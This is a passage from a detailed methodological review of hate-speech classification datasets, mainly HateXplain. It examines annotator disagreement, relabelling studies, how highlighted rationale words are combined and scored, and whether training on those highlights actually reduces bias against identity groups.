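The in-group reading matters most for reclaimed words. An annotator who considers "queer" a slur would call the invented post "Only my queers are invited tonight" offensive under the strict reading, but would probably call it normal if a gay person wrote it. Flagging the post is a false positive only under the in-group reading, so the choice of reading can change a classifier's measured bias against gay people.

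The relaxed and in-group labels were the same for 96% to 100% of the posts. Perhaps the labels rarely depended on the writer's identity, or perhaps the authors could not imagine how a group member's view would differ from their own.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, looked for evidence about the writer instead. Among the HateXplain test tweets on which the original workers had disagreed, they found 76 that were still online. Three of the authors read each one alongside two other tweets by the same user. One tweet, which HateXplain's workers had seen without the others, used a racial slur to say who an event was for. Another tweet from the same account referred to "we as a black community".

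Xiao and colleagues changed 37 of the 76 labels, or 49%. They chose only disputed tweets, so this figure is not an error rate for HateXplain. They also applied a new definition of hate speech, so the extra tweets may not explain most of the changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted with that definition, matched 63% of the new labels when given only the original tweet and 66% when also given the extra tweets. It matched only 46% of the old labels.

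Another option is to ask members of the group a post is about to rate it. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups from the ToxiGen dataset and added versions set in an invented conversation. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic.

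Some of this disagreement would occur between any two panels. If every annotator misjudged 20% of posts at random, two panels of three would disagree on about 19% (2 × 0.104 × 0.896). But chance would not produce consistent differences in one direction. A bias test that relies on outsiders' labels is therefore more likely to hide false positives on posts about women and missed attacks on Asian people.

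### An audit of the annotators

Arhin and colleagues also found that one HateXplain worker voted on 5,730 posts, 28% of the dataset and about 24 times the average. A worker's vote decides the label whenever the other two workers disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found split votes on 49% of the training posts. In each two-to-one split, two of the three votes decide the label, so a typical worker decides about a third of the labels they vote on. At that rate, this worker would have decided nearly 1,900 labels. These would be spread across the training and test posts, so a classifier could improve its score by learning this worker's habits.

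In their audit, Arhin and colleagues also found that a single HateXplain worker had labelled a post about a "stupid rich hoe" normal but another post with similar vulgar language offensive. They give only a few examples of this kind of inconsistency, so it's unclear how common it is.

Other posts had too little context for anyone to judge. HateXplain includes the text "why Arabs lose wars", which could be a taunt or the title of a military history. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four experienced annotators rechecked 91 comments from a German dataset. Each annotator marked between 18 and 45 of them as lacking context, so they disagreed about which comments could be judged.

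For SBIC, which records annotators' race, Arhin and colleagues calculated how often each group opposed the final label:

| Annotators' race | Judgements | Opposed the final label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 117,616 | 12.2% |
| Hispanic | 8,981 | 14.3% |
| Asian | 8,719 | 14.6% |
| Black | 5,522 | 17.4% |
| Native | 550 | 7.5% |
| Other | 4,025 | 3.0% |
| Not available | 1,725 | 23.3% |

White annotators made 80% of the judgements, so a Black annotator would usually have been in a minority on the panel. If the two groups see some posts differently, majority voting will favour the white annotators' view. The figures fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. SBIC had 307 annotators, who averaged about 480 judgements each. At that rate, the 5,522 judgements by Black annotators would have come from about a dozen people, and one or two unusual annotators could account for much of the difference.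 The low rates for Native annotators and those listed as "other" also don't fit a simple pattern of minorities being outvoted.

The paper's text describes the 17.4% as the share of Black annotators who opposed a final label at least once. The figure is more plausible as a share of judgements, because each annotator made hundreds of them, so nearly every annotator would have opposed a final label at least once.

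### Reviewing only the classifier's errors

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to attend to the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted. The model's prediction differed from the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate-speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. For example, some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled "hateful" had no clear target.

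Eilertsen and colleagues then tested the model without those 335 posts. Accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814, and macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, rose from 0.682 to 0.796. They also report a relative improvement of 9.9% in subgroup bias, but give no results for individual groups. They suggest that standard benchmarks may underestimate such models, but accept that some of the disputed labels may reflect legitimate disagreement.

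Most of the increase in accuracy is simple arithmetic, because the reviewers looked only at posts the model had got wrong and so removed only model errors. The next table shows accuracy under different treatments of the test set. The last row assumes, for illustration, that 265 of the 1,325 labels the model matched (20%) were also wrong.

| Treatment of the test set | Correct | Posts | Accuracy |
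|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,325 | 1,922 | 68.9% |
| Remove 335 posts at random | about 1,094 | 1,587 | 68.9% |
| Remove 335 of the model's errors | 1,325 | 1,587 | 83.5% |
| Correct 335 labels in the model's favour | 1,660 | 1,922 | 86.4% |
| Also correct 265 labels against the model | 1,395 | 1,922 | 72.6% |

Removing any 335 errors would have raised accuracy to 83.5%, even if the reviewers had chosen them at random. The published figure of 81.4% is slightly lower, probably because it is an average of five training runs. Some posts that one run got wrong would have been correct in another, so removing them also removed some correct answers from those other runs.

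The review provides some evidence that HateXplain has questionable labels. It doesn't show that the model is more accurate than its original score indicated, because nobody checked the labels that matched the model's predictions. If about a quarter of those were also wrong, correcting every label would leave accuracy unchanged.

The model's errors are also an unusual sample of posts. Muhumuza and colleagues found that an ordinary BERT classifier was right on 80% of the test posts on which all three workers agreed, but on only 58% of the others. Disputed posts, which make up half of the test set, therefore accounted for about two thirds of its errors. Reviewers can easily find a reason to reject any label on such a post. Eilertsen and colleagues' reviewers also knew that a model had disagreed with every label they reviewed.

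Subgroup scores can rise in the same way. In the earlier worked example, deleting the normal subgroup post that scored 0.75 would raise the BPSN AUC from 0.75 to 1.00, just as relabelling it did. If reviewers tend to mistake the same harmless posts about a group for toxic ones as a classifier does, they will delete posts that the classifier misclassifies, and the bias test will miss errors it should count.

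In a similar medical practice, called discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution, researchers retest only the patients for whom a new test and an imperfect reference test disagree. According to the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, this is "typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates". The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, gives the problem special attention in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated and reported the discordant results but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance. Eilertsen and colleagues could have published their 335 disputed labels in the same way, without the filtered scores.

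### What a fair check would need

A fair check would use a random sample of posts and hide both the original labels and the classifier's answers from the reviewers. To focus on the errors, reviewers could check all 597 along with 300 random posts from the 1,325 matches, mixed in random order. Each of the 300 would then count about 4.4 times in the results, so that together they represent all the matches. Correcting labels would be better than deleting posts, because deleting posts makes the test easier.

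The check would also need results for each group. Estimating a 20% rate of wrong labels to within five percentage points takes about 250 posts per group. HateXplain's test set has too few posts about most groups, so researchers would have to include training posts. These are just as useful for checking the labels because the same workers labelled them.

Reviewers would still disagree with one another, so a single error rate would hide how much the number of "wrong" labels depends on how many reviewers must agree. In *Digital Guardians*, each of the four annotators changed between 16 and 26 of the 91 labels, but all four rejected the original label in only five cases.

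Reviewers cannot resolve some disputes because there is no correct answer. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some HateXplain workers called hateful and others offensive. In 58% of the pairs of workers who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. These workers had apparently noticed the same words but disagreed about when offensive speech becomes hateful, and a new panel could disagree with them all.

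The distinction between "hateful" and "offensive" doesn't affect bias tests that merge the two classes. Of the 950 split votes in the test set, 405 were only between these two labels. In the other 545, one worker disagreed with the other two about whether the post was toxic at all. These 545 posts make up 28% of the test set, and a second opinion on them could most easily change a bias score.

Relabelling does not always raise scores much. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to relabel selected posts in four datasets. They chose posts that resembled examples a classifier had misjudged in a separate set of 500. For three classifiers trained on relabelled posts from the other three datasets, also relabelling HateXplain's test posts raised F1 by only 0.010 to 0.015. All three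 classifiers still scored lower than those trained and tested on the original labels. GPT-4o's labels may also be wrong, so these results help show how much relabelling changes scores, but not how accurate HateXplain's labels are.

For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau had six trained students relabel about 11,500 posts from HateXplain and four other datasets for toxicity and target group. Comparing the students' labels with the originals could provide a human check on far more HateXplain posts than Arhin and colleagues' 100. The students' alpha for toxicity was 0.56, compared with 0.46 for HateXplain's class labels, although the students had only two classes to choose from. But even across all five datasets, they tagged only 272 posts as about Asian people and 188 as about refugees.

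## How highlighted words are collected and combined

Highlighted words are meant to record what the original annotators reacted to in a post, whereas relabelling the post shows only whether other people agree with its label. The highlights in a dataset depend on who made them, which posts those annotators saw, and how the dataset's creators combined them when several people highlighted the same post.

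### From film reviews to hate speech

The practice of highlighting the reasons for a label comes from work on film reviews. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators mark these reasons in order to train classifiers on fewer examples. Annotators highlighted passages that would persuade someone to see the film in a positive review, or put someone off in a negative one. They were asked to highlight enough passages to make a convincing case, but did not have to mark every relevant one.

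For each highlighted passage, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without that passage and trained the classifier to label the copy with less confidence than the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting only half of the reviews still gave 91.7%. But the highlights did not contain all the evidence. A classifier trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than one trained on everything except those passages.

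Some disagreement between annotators came from how thorough they were. One student marked about five passages per review, and another marked about ten. The second student marked 70% of the passages the first had chosen, but the first marked only 42% of the second's.

Four passages that one annotator gave as reasons for a positive label also overlapped with another annotator's reasons for a negative one. One of the four began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A highlight therefore shows where an annotator found evidence, but not how the annotator interpreted it.

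Mathew and colleagues adapted the method for HateXplain. When a majority had found a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted words in it to explain that label. The researchers tried to give this task to the workers who had labelled the post, but this was not always possible, so some highlighters were explaining a label that other people had chosen.

Even the original workers may not have been explaining their own votes. Mathew and colleagues describe the highlights in one place as reasons for the annotators' own decision, and in another as words that could justify the final class label. The difference matters when a worker votes "offensive" and the majority votes "hateful". If workers were all justifying the same final label, that could also explain why Muhumuza and colleagues found that workers who chose different labels often highlighted the same words.

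### No highlights on harmless posts

HateXplain's annotators highlighted an average of about 5.5 words per toxic post, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4 words. The three content words they highlighted most often in hateful posts were a slur for Black people, a slur for Jews and "moslems". In offensive posts, they were an insult for people with intellectual disabilities, a vulgar word for women and "white". Two of these words, "moslems" and "white", only name a group.

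HateXplain's annotators highlighted nothing in normal posts, so the dataset never records why a harmless post about a group is harmless. For example, the invented post "My refugee neighbours fixed my bike" could receive the label "normal" and the tag "Refugee", but no highlight would mark "fixed my bike" as the part that makes it friendly. When a group's name is highlighted, it is always as part of the evidence that a post is toxic.

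Film reviews don't have this problem because annotators gave reasons for both labels. Reasons for harmlessness are harder to collect, since a post may be harmless only because it contains nothing hostile. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) met this difficulty with tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. They left out the neutral class because annotators had highlighted the whole text of most neutral tweets.

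Some harmless posts contain words that show why they are harmless. When someone quotes a slur to condemn it, an annotator could highlight the condemning words. Among normal posts, dataset creators could ask for reasons only on those that mention a group or contain a word from the hate-speech list. These are also the posts where false positives most harm the groups in a bias test.

Without such highlights, researchers can compare a classifier's explanations with people's only on toxic posts. Resck and colleagues therefore calculated their explanation scores on HateXplain for the hateful class alone. If a classifier wrongly flags the post about the bike because of the word "refugee", the error doesn't affect those scores.

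### Turning several people's marks into one target

A classifier based on attention gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To train one on human highlights, Mathew and colleagues needed target weights of the same form. They rescaled the averaged highlights with a function called softmax:

weight of word i = exp(aᵢ/τ) / (exp(a₁/τ) + … + exp(aₙ/τ))

Here aᵢ is the share of highlighters who chose word i, and n is the number of words. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the marked words. Suppose three people read the invented post "Useless refugees arrived yesterday". All three highlight "useless" and two highlight "refugees".

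| Word | Average mark | Average divided by the total | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| refugees | 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| arrived | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

At a temperature of 1, the two words that nobody marked still get 30% of the weight. This share is larger in longer posts. If all three people mark the same five words in a 23-word post, the other 18 words together get 57% of the weight. At a temperature of 0.2, they get about 2%.

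A low temperature also exaggerates small disagreements. Only one annotator left "refugees" unmarked, but at a temperature of 0.2 the word gets less than a fifth of the weight of "useless". Mathew and colleagues tuned the temperature on the development posts and chose their settings for classification performance. The human attention a word like "refugees" appears to receive therefore depends partly on which settings made the classifier more accurate.

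In normal posts, every word gets the same weight, so each word in a four-word post gets 0.25. This target discourages a classifier from concentrating on a group's name in such posts. It also means that in a post containing "fixed my bike", "my" gets as much weight as "fixed" or "bike".

Other researchers keep a simple list of highlighted words instead of weights. A majority rule keeps the words that most highlighters marked, and a union keeps every word that anyone marked. One HateXplain post insults people who support "illegal immigration and islamic culture refugees". Two annotators called it hateful and one called it offensive. Their highlights give the following results:

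| Words | Highlighted by | Majority | Union | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | Three people | Kept | Kept | 1 |
| illegal, liberal | Two people | Kept | Kept | 2/3 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | One person | Dropped | Kept | 1/3 |
| All other words | Nobody | Dropped | Dropped | 0 |

The rule for combining highlights determines whether "refugees" counts as a reason for the label. A classifier that relies on the word matches the union of the annotators' highlights but not the majority's. The annotator who marked "refugees" was also the one who called the post offensive rather than hateful, so the majority rule removes that person's view of both the label and the reasons.

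A majority rule is also ambiguous for posts with two highlighters. If only one of them marks a word, the word's average is 0.5. Counting 0.5 as a majority keeps every word that either person marked, while requiring more than 0.5 keeps only the words that both marked.

### Comparing a classifier's reasons with people's

Mathew and colleagues took their measures of explanation quality from ERASER, a benchmark published in 2020. Some measure plausibility, which is how well the words given to explain a classifier's decision match the words people highlighted. Others measure faithfulness, which is whether those words actually influenced the decision.

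Suppose annotators highlighted "useless", "refugees", "go" and "home" in the invented post "Those useless refugees should all go home". A classifier gives the post a 0.90 probability of being toxic and appears to rely most on "useless", "refugees", "all" and "home". The probability is 0.35 without those last four words and 0.84 with only those four.

| Measure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
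| IOU F1 | Divides the number of shared words by the number that either side chose, counts a match above 0.5, and calculates F1 from the matches | 3/5 = 0.60, a match |
| Token F1 | Combines precision and recall for individual words | 0.75 |
| AUPRC | Measures precision and recall at every possible cut-off for the classifier's word scores | Requires a score for every word |
| Comprehensiveness | Subtracts the probability without the chosen words from the original probability | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
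| Sufficiency | Subtracts the probability with only the chosen words from the original probability | 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 |

IOU stands for "intersection over union", and AUPRC for "area under the precision-recall curve". An AUPRC of 1 means every highlighted word scored above every unhighlighted one. Higher values are better for all the measures except sufficiency, where a low value means the chosen words were enough for the classifier to reach nearly the same probability.

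The cut-off makes IOU F1 sensitive to single words. If the classifier had chosen "should" instead of "home", token F1 would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.50, but the post would no longer have counted as a match at all. IOU F1 also depends on how many words the classifier chooses. Mathew and colleagues take a classifier's top five words as its rationale because annotators marked about five on average. If researchers calculate IOU over whole posts, a classifier that must choose five words can never match an annotator who marked only two, because the overlap is at most 2/5.

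Plausibility also depends on how researchers identify the words the classifier relied on. They can read its attention weights or use LIME, which removes words at random and measures how the prediction changes. For one recurrent neural network trained on the highlights, Mathew and colleagues report a token F1 of 0.506 using attention and 0.407 using LIME. For BERT trained on the highlights, they report 0.411 using attention and 0.452 using LIME. The classifier was the same in each pair, so these differences come entirely from the method.

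Researchers disagree about negative sufficiency, which occurs when a classifier is more confident given only the chosen words than given the whole post. Mathew and colleagues regard the lowest value in their study, −0.082, as the best result. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, treat a value of −0.036 for another model as a sign of inconsistency. Their concern makes sense for hate speech because a post may quote an insult to criticise it, and a classifier that becomes more confident without the criticism has probably failed to account for important context.

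None of these measures detects bias between groups. Annotators often highlighted group names in toxic posts, so a classifier that treats those names as signs of toxicity can have a high plausibility score. Its false positives on harmless posts don't lower the score because those posts have no highlights. Faithfulness doesn't require human highlights, so researchers could measure it on harmless posts too. A high faithfulness score there could confirm that the word "refugee" caused a false positive, but the error would not lower the score.

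Researchers also debate whether plausibility should be a goal at all. Resck and colleagues report that critics worry an explanation method trained to sound convincing could hide how a model really works. The team responds that it retrains the classifier and leaves the explanation method unchanged. This deals with the risk of misleading explanations, but a classifier trained to use people's reasons can still learn their prejudices.

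### How the choice of highlights changes the ranking

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on how researchers combine highlights. They retrained BERT models with two existing methods. MRP, by Kim and colleagues, hides some of the highlight marks and trains the model to fill them in before it learns the class labels. SRA, by Eilertsen and colleagues, trains the model to classify posts and attend to the highlighted words at the same time.

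For each method, Muscato and colleagues tried majority highlights, the union of all annotators' highlights, randomly sampled words, all words, and "soft" highlights that preserve how many people marked each word. The soft versions also replaced the majority label with the annotators' votes, so a post with two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" was labeled two thirds hateful and one third offensive.

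The next table gives results on HateXplain for the best version of each type. SOFT-LOSS and KLREG are soft versions that use different formulas for the training error. Soft accuracy compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes.

| Method | Highlights | Accuracy | Soft accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | Majority | 0.704 | 0.688 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
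| MRP | Union | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| MRP | Soft, KLREG | 0.704 | 0.655 | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| SRA | Majority | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA | Union | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| SRA | Random | 0.659 | 0.676 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| SRA | Soft, SOFT-LOSS | 0.687 | 0.702 | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 |
| SRA | Soft, KLREG | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

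The best model depends on the measure. MRP has the highest accuracy, SRA with SOFT-LOSS has the highest soft accuracy, and SRA with KLREG has the highest token F1 and AUPRC. MRP models trained on majority highlights and on union highlights are almost equally accurate, but the union model has a much higher IOU F1 and a much lower AUPRC. Across the configurations that Muscato and colleagues compared, the correlation between these two plausibility measures was only 0.01.

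A model trained on randomly sampled words has the highest IOU F1, at 0.557, compared with 0.539 for the model trained on majority highlights. The difference is small and may be due to chance. A model trained on random words should not score highest on a measure of agreement with human reasons, unless annotators had highlighted most of the sampled words.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer highlights generally improve both classification and explanations. The HateXplain results support this only weakly. The soft versions changed the labels along with the highlights, so an improvement could come from either. Neither soft SRA version has a higher IOU F1 than the majority version, and the two soft versions differ from each other by 0.158.

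Each model also had only one random seed, and other seeds might have produced a different order. The significance tests compare ordinary measures with their soft counterparts, such as accuracy with soft accuracy, rather than models trained on different highlights, so they don't show whether the order is reliable. On HateXplain, none of the differences between ordinary and soft measures was significant.

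Two of the printed formulas are puzzling as well. The formula for IOU F1, 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), always gives the same value as token F1 for a single post, yet the reported results for the two measures are far apart. The formula for soft accuracy multiplies each class's share of the votes by the model's probability for that class and adds the results. For a post with two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive", a model that reproduces the votes exactly would score 5/9, while a model that is certain of "hateful" would score 6/9. If Muscato and colleagues used this formula, their soft accuracy rewards models for ignoring disagreement among annotators.

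### How far highlighters agree

Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for HateXplain's class labels and 0.49 for its highlights. Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.46 for the labels. The two label figures may differ because of how each team treated the 919 undecided posts, or because of whether they counted a disagreement between "hateful" and "normal" as worse than one between "hateful" and "offensive".

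Annotators highlighted words only in posts that a majority already considered toxic. This excluded many disputes over whether there was anything to highlight, so the higher alpha for highlights doesn't mean that people agree more about why a post is toxic than about whether it is.

Estimates of how much annotators' highlights overlap vary. The overlap between two people is the number of words both marked divided by the number at least one marked. Mathew and colleagues report an average of 0.54, compared with 0.36 for sets of five random words. Muscato and colleagues report 0.35 for the same dataset, about the same as that random baseline.

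The figure of 0.35 for random words seems too high. If two people each chose five words at random from a post of 23, their expected overlap would be only 0.13. An overlap of 0.35 would be typical of ten-word posts. Very short posts could raise the average, as could including comparisons of a set with itself. If chance overlap is 0.13, even Muscato and colleagues' lower estimate is well above it.

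People also disagree about how well highlighted words explain a label. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's highlighted words for 40 HateXplain posts on a scale from 1 to 5. Plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 for a joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts to bring sandwiches. The joke contains no slur, and raters had to decide whether words such as "real women" explained the label.

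Muscato and colleagues did not measure bias between groups, though HateXplain's tags would make this possible. Comparing the majority and union models would be especially useful because the two rules can produce different results on whether a group's name is a reason for a toxic label, as they did for "refugees".

### Other ways to collect highlights

Later datasets differ in who highlighted the words and how much disagreement their creators accepted. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) contains highlights for posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. HateBRXplain contains highlights for Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians' Instagram posts, and Vargas and colleagues later added moral labels and a new set of highlights to the same comments. For SemEval-2021, a language-processing research contest, the organisers had crowdworkers mark the toxic passages in some of Jigsaw's Civil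 Comments data.

| Dataset | Texts | Highlighters | Information about groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 20,148 English posts | Two or three people per toxic post | Group tags on toxic and normal posts |
| SemEval-2021 toxic spans | About 10,000 English comments | Crowdworkers | Jigsaw's identity tags, where available |
| HateBRXplain | 7,000 Portuguese comments | Two experts | Targets of hate speech |
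| Moral rationales | The same 7,000 comments | Two experts | Gender and party of the politician |
| X-MuTeST | 16,830 posts in three languages | Three people per language | None described |

In the early rounds of X-MuTeST, agreement was between 61% and 80%. Rehman and colleagues considered this too low, so they held more guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the posts again. Agreement then rose to a kappa of 0.81 to 0.85. Like alpha, kappa corrects for chance agreement.

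Repeating the annotation can remove careless mistakes and clear up vague instructions, but it also teaches annotators to apply the same rule. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that other readers would choose those words independently. For example, if the guidance told annotators always to mark a group's name, they could agree perfectly and still produce highlights that train classifiers to treat the name as a sign of hate.

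X-MuTeST also treats harmless posts differently from HateXplain. Annotators marked every word in them as 0, and Rehman and colleagues' formula for the attention error multiplies each word's contribution by its mark, so the error for a harmless post is always 0, however much attention the classifier gives to a group's name. HateXplain gives all words in a harmless post equal weight, which discourages the classifier from focusing on the name. Rehman and colleagues describe no group tags and report no bias scores, so a researcher would have to tag the posts or search them for group names before testing for bias.

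The two experts who annotated HateBRXplain agreed more than HateXplain's crowdworkers did. Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.75 for HateBRXplain's labels and 0.62 for its highlights. Expertise may have helped, but the task was also easier because it had two classes instead of three. Researchers could use the nine targets recorded for hate speech to see which groups are attacked in the comments a classifier misses, but not whose harmless comments it flags.

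For the moral rationales, annotators chose up to three moral themes per comment, such as harm, cheating or degradation, and highlighted the shortest passage that expressed each one. In a comment condemning someone for celebrating the deaths of millions of Jews, they marked the phrase about the celebration, the word "disgusting" and the word "stupid" as evidence for three separate themes. This separates reasons that HateXplain would combine into one set of highlighted words.

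Vargas and colleagues deliberately chose two annotators with different backgrounds. One was liberal and the other conservative, one was white and the other Black, and they came from different regions of Brazil. But the models learned only from the first annotator's highlights, so the training target reflects neither the second annotator's perspective nor any disagreement between the two.

The agreement scores for the moral labels, from 0.61 to 0.81, are hard to interpret because Vargas and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two annotators choose neighbouring categories. Moral themes have no natural order, so which ones count as neighbours depends on how the researchers numbered them.

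Vargas and colleagues tested for bias using lists of identity words instead of annotated tags. Their gender list includes "woman", "man" and "gay", as well as slurs for gay men and lesbians. The race list includes "monkey", which can be a racist insult or refer to the animal. Such lists miss indirect references, and few comments containing slurs are likely to be harmless. The dataset also includes the gender of the politician who wrote the original post, so researchers could compare error rates for comments addressed to women and men without using word lists.

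*BanHADEX* (Raquib, Mazumder and colleagues) provides human explanations for 19,203 Bangla YouTube comments, along with seven categories of hate. The categories have a similar limitation to HateBRXplain's targets, since they can divide up the hateful comments but not the harmless ones.

The toxic spans from SemEval-2021 could help researchers separate attacks on a group from other toxic comments that mention it. Annotators gave each toxic passage a type, such as insult, threat or identity-based attack. In the earlier example about a gay neighbour, an annotator would probably mark only "moron" and label it an insult. Researchers could then remove this comment from the toxic comments in the gay subgroup, and the BNSP AUC would measure more precisely how well a classifier catches attacks on gay people.

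Researchers could do this only for comments that also have identity tags. The organisers selected only comments that a majority of Jigsaw's raters had called toxic, so to calculate the BPSN AUC, researchers would have to add harmless comments from the rest of the Civil Comments data, where nobody highlighted any words.

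## Does training on highlighted words reduce bias?

Highlights make a dataset more expensive, and one reason to collect them is to try to make classifiers less biased. Training a classifier to attend to, or to predict, the words that annotators highlighted is called rationale supervision. Mathew and colleagues reported in 2020 that it reduced bias on HateXplain, and several later papers build on that result. The experiments that isolate the effect of the highlights provide much weaker evidence that they reduce bias.

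### Why highlights might help

Dixon and colleagues found an imbalance in which a group's name appears mostly in toxic training posts. Class labels alone don't correct this, but highlights also show which words annotators considered toxic. If annotators mark "useless" in a toxic post and leave "refugees" unmarked, a classifier that follows the highlights should learn to rely on the insult. Harmless posts about refugees would then get low toxicity scores because they contain no insult.

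However, HateXplain's annotators often highlighted group names, so in many posts the highlights direct the classifier towards the name. Mathew and colleagues nevertheless credit these highlighted names with reducing bias, without explaining how. One possible explanation is that a name gets extra weight in toxic posts but not in harmless ones, so the classifier may have to use the surrounding words to tell the two kinds of post apart.

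Mathew and colleagues trained their models to minimise the sum of two errors, called losses:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

The classification loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The attention loss is −(t₁ ln a₁ + … + tₙ ln aₙ), where tᵢ is the target weight of word i, calculated from the highlights, and aᵢ is the model's attention to that word. A larger λ gives more weight in training to matching the model's attention to the annotators' highlights.

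In the earlier example "Useless refugees arrived yesterday", the target weights at a temperature of 0.2 were 0.83 for "useless", 0.16 for "refugees" and 0.01 for each of the other words. If the model spreads its attention evenly, the attention loss is about 1.4. If its attention weights are 0.80, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.02, the loss is about 0.5. With λ at 1, this improvement of 0.9 lowers the total loss about as much as raising p from 0.4 to nearly 1. With λ at 100 the effect is a hundred times larger, and with λ at 0.001 it hardly matters.

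A model can attend more to the words people highlighted without becoming less biased. Mathew and colleagues supervised attention only in the last of BERT's 12 layers, from a marker at the start of the post that the model uses for classification. By that layer, the model's representation of "useless" already contains information from the words around it, so the model can attend to "useless" and still be influenced by "refugees". An attention weight also doesn't show whether a word makes the model more or less likely to call a post toxic.

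### HateXplain's original results

| Model | Trained on highlights | Accuracy | GMB subgroup | GMB BPSN | GMB BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without attention | No | 0.595 | 0.640 | 0.604 | 0.671 |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| Recurrent network with attention | Yes | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
| BERT | No | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
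| BERT | Yes | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

Mathew and colleagues' claim that models trained on highlights did better on all the bias metrics holds for BERT but not for the recurrent network, whose BPSN score fell from 0.662 to 0.636. That score measures false positives on harmless posts about a group, which highlights were supposed to reduce. The score did rise compared with the network without attention, but those two models differ in design as well as training.

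The figure of 0.636 also appears in Mathew and colleagues' published conference paper, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* reprints it. Eilertsen and colleagues instead print 0.691, which is the same network's subgroup score, so they probably copied the wrong column. In their table, training on highlights appears to raise the BPSN score by 0.029, but it lowered the score by 0.026.

BERT's subgroup score rose by 0.045, but chance variation in one small group can change a GMB score by that much, and Mathew and colleagues report no repeated runs.

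BERT's attention matched the highlighted words less well after training on them, although this training should have improved the match. Its token F1 fell from 0.497 to 0.411, and its AUPRC from 0.778 to 0.626. If BERT did become less biased, it apparently wasn't because it had learned to attend to the words annotators highlighted.

Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, trained BERT the same way with four values of λ. The first row of the table gives the original result for comparison.

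| Source | λ | Accuracy | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | 100 | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
| Mehra and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.669 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.790 | 0.445 | 0.685 |
| Mehra and colleagues | 1 | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.799 | 0.554 | 0.840 |
| Mehra and colleagues | 10 | 0.685 | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.788 | 0.553 | 0.842 |
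| Mehra and colleagues | 100 | 0.689 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 | 0.567 | 0.868 |

Mehra and colleagues got a subgroup score of 0.761 at a λ of 100, the value Mathew and colleagues say they used. That is almost the same as the original score for BERT without highlights. They got their best subgroup and BPSN scores at a λ of 0.001, where the highlights had almost no influence.

Apart from accuracy, the original result looks more like Mehra and colleagues' run with λ at 0.001 than their run with λ at 100. Perhaps Mathew and colleagues actually tested a model with a very low λ. This would explain why its attention matched the highlights so poorly, but it would also mean the highlights probably didn't cause the drop in bias. This is only a guess, because Mehra and colleagues report no repeated runs either. Anyone could check it by retraining the model several times at both settings with the public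 code.

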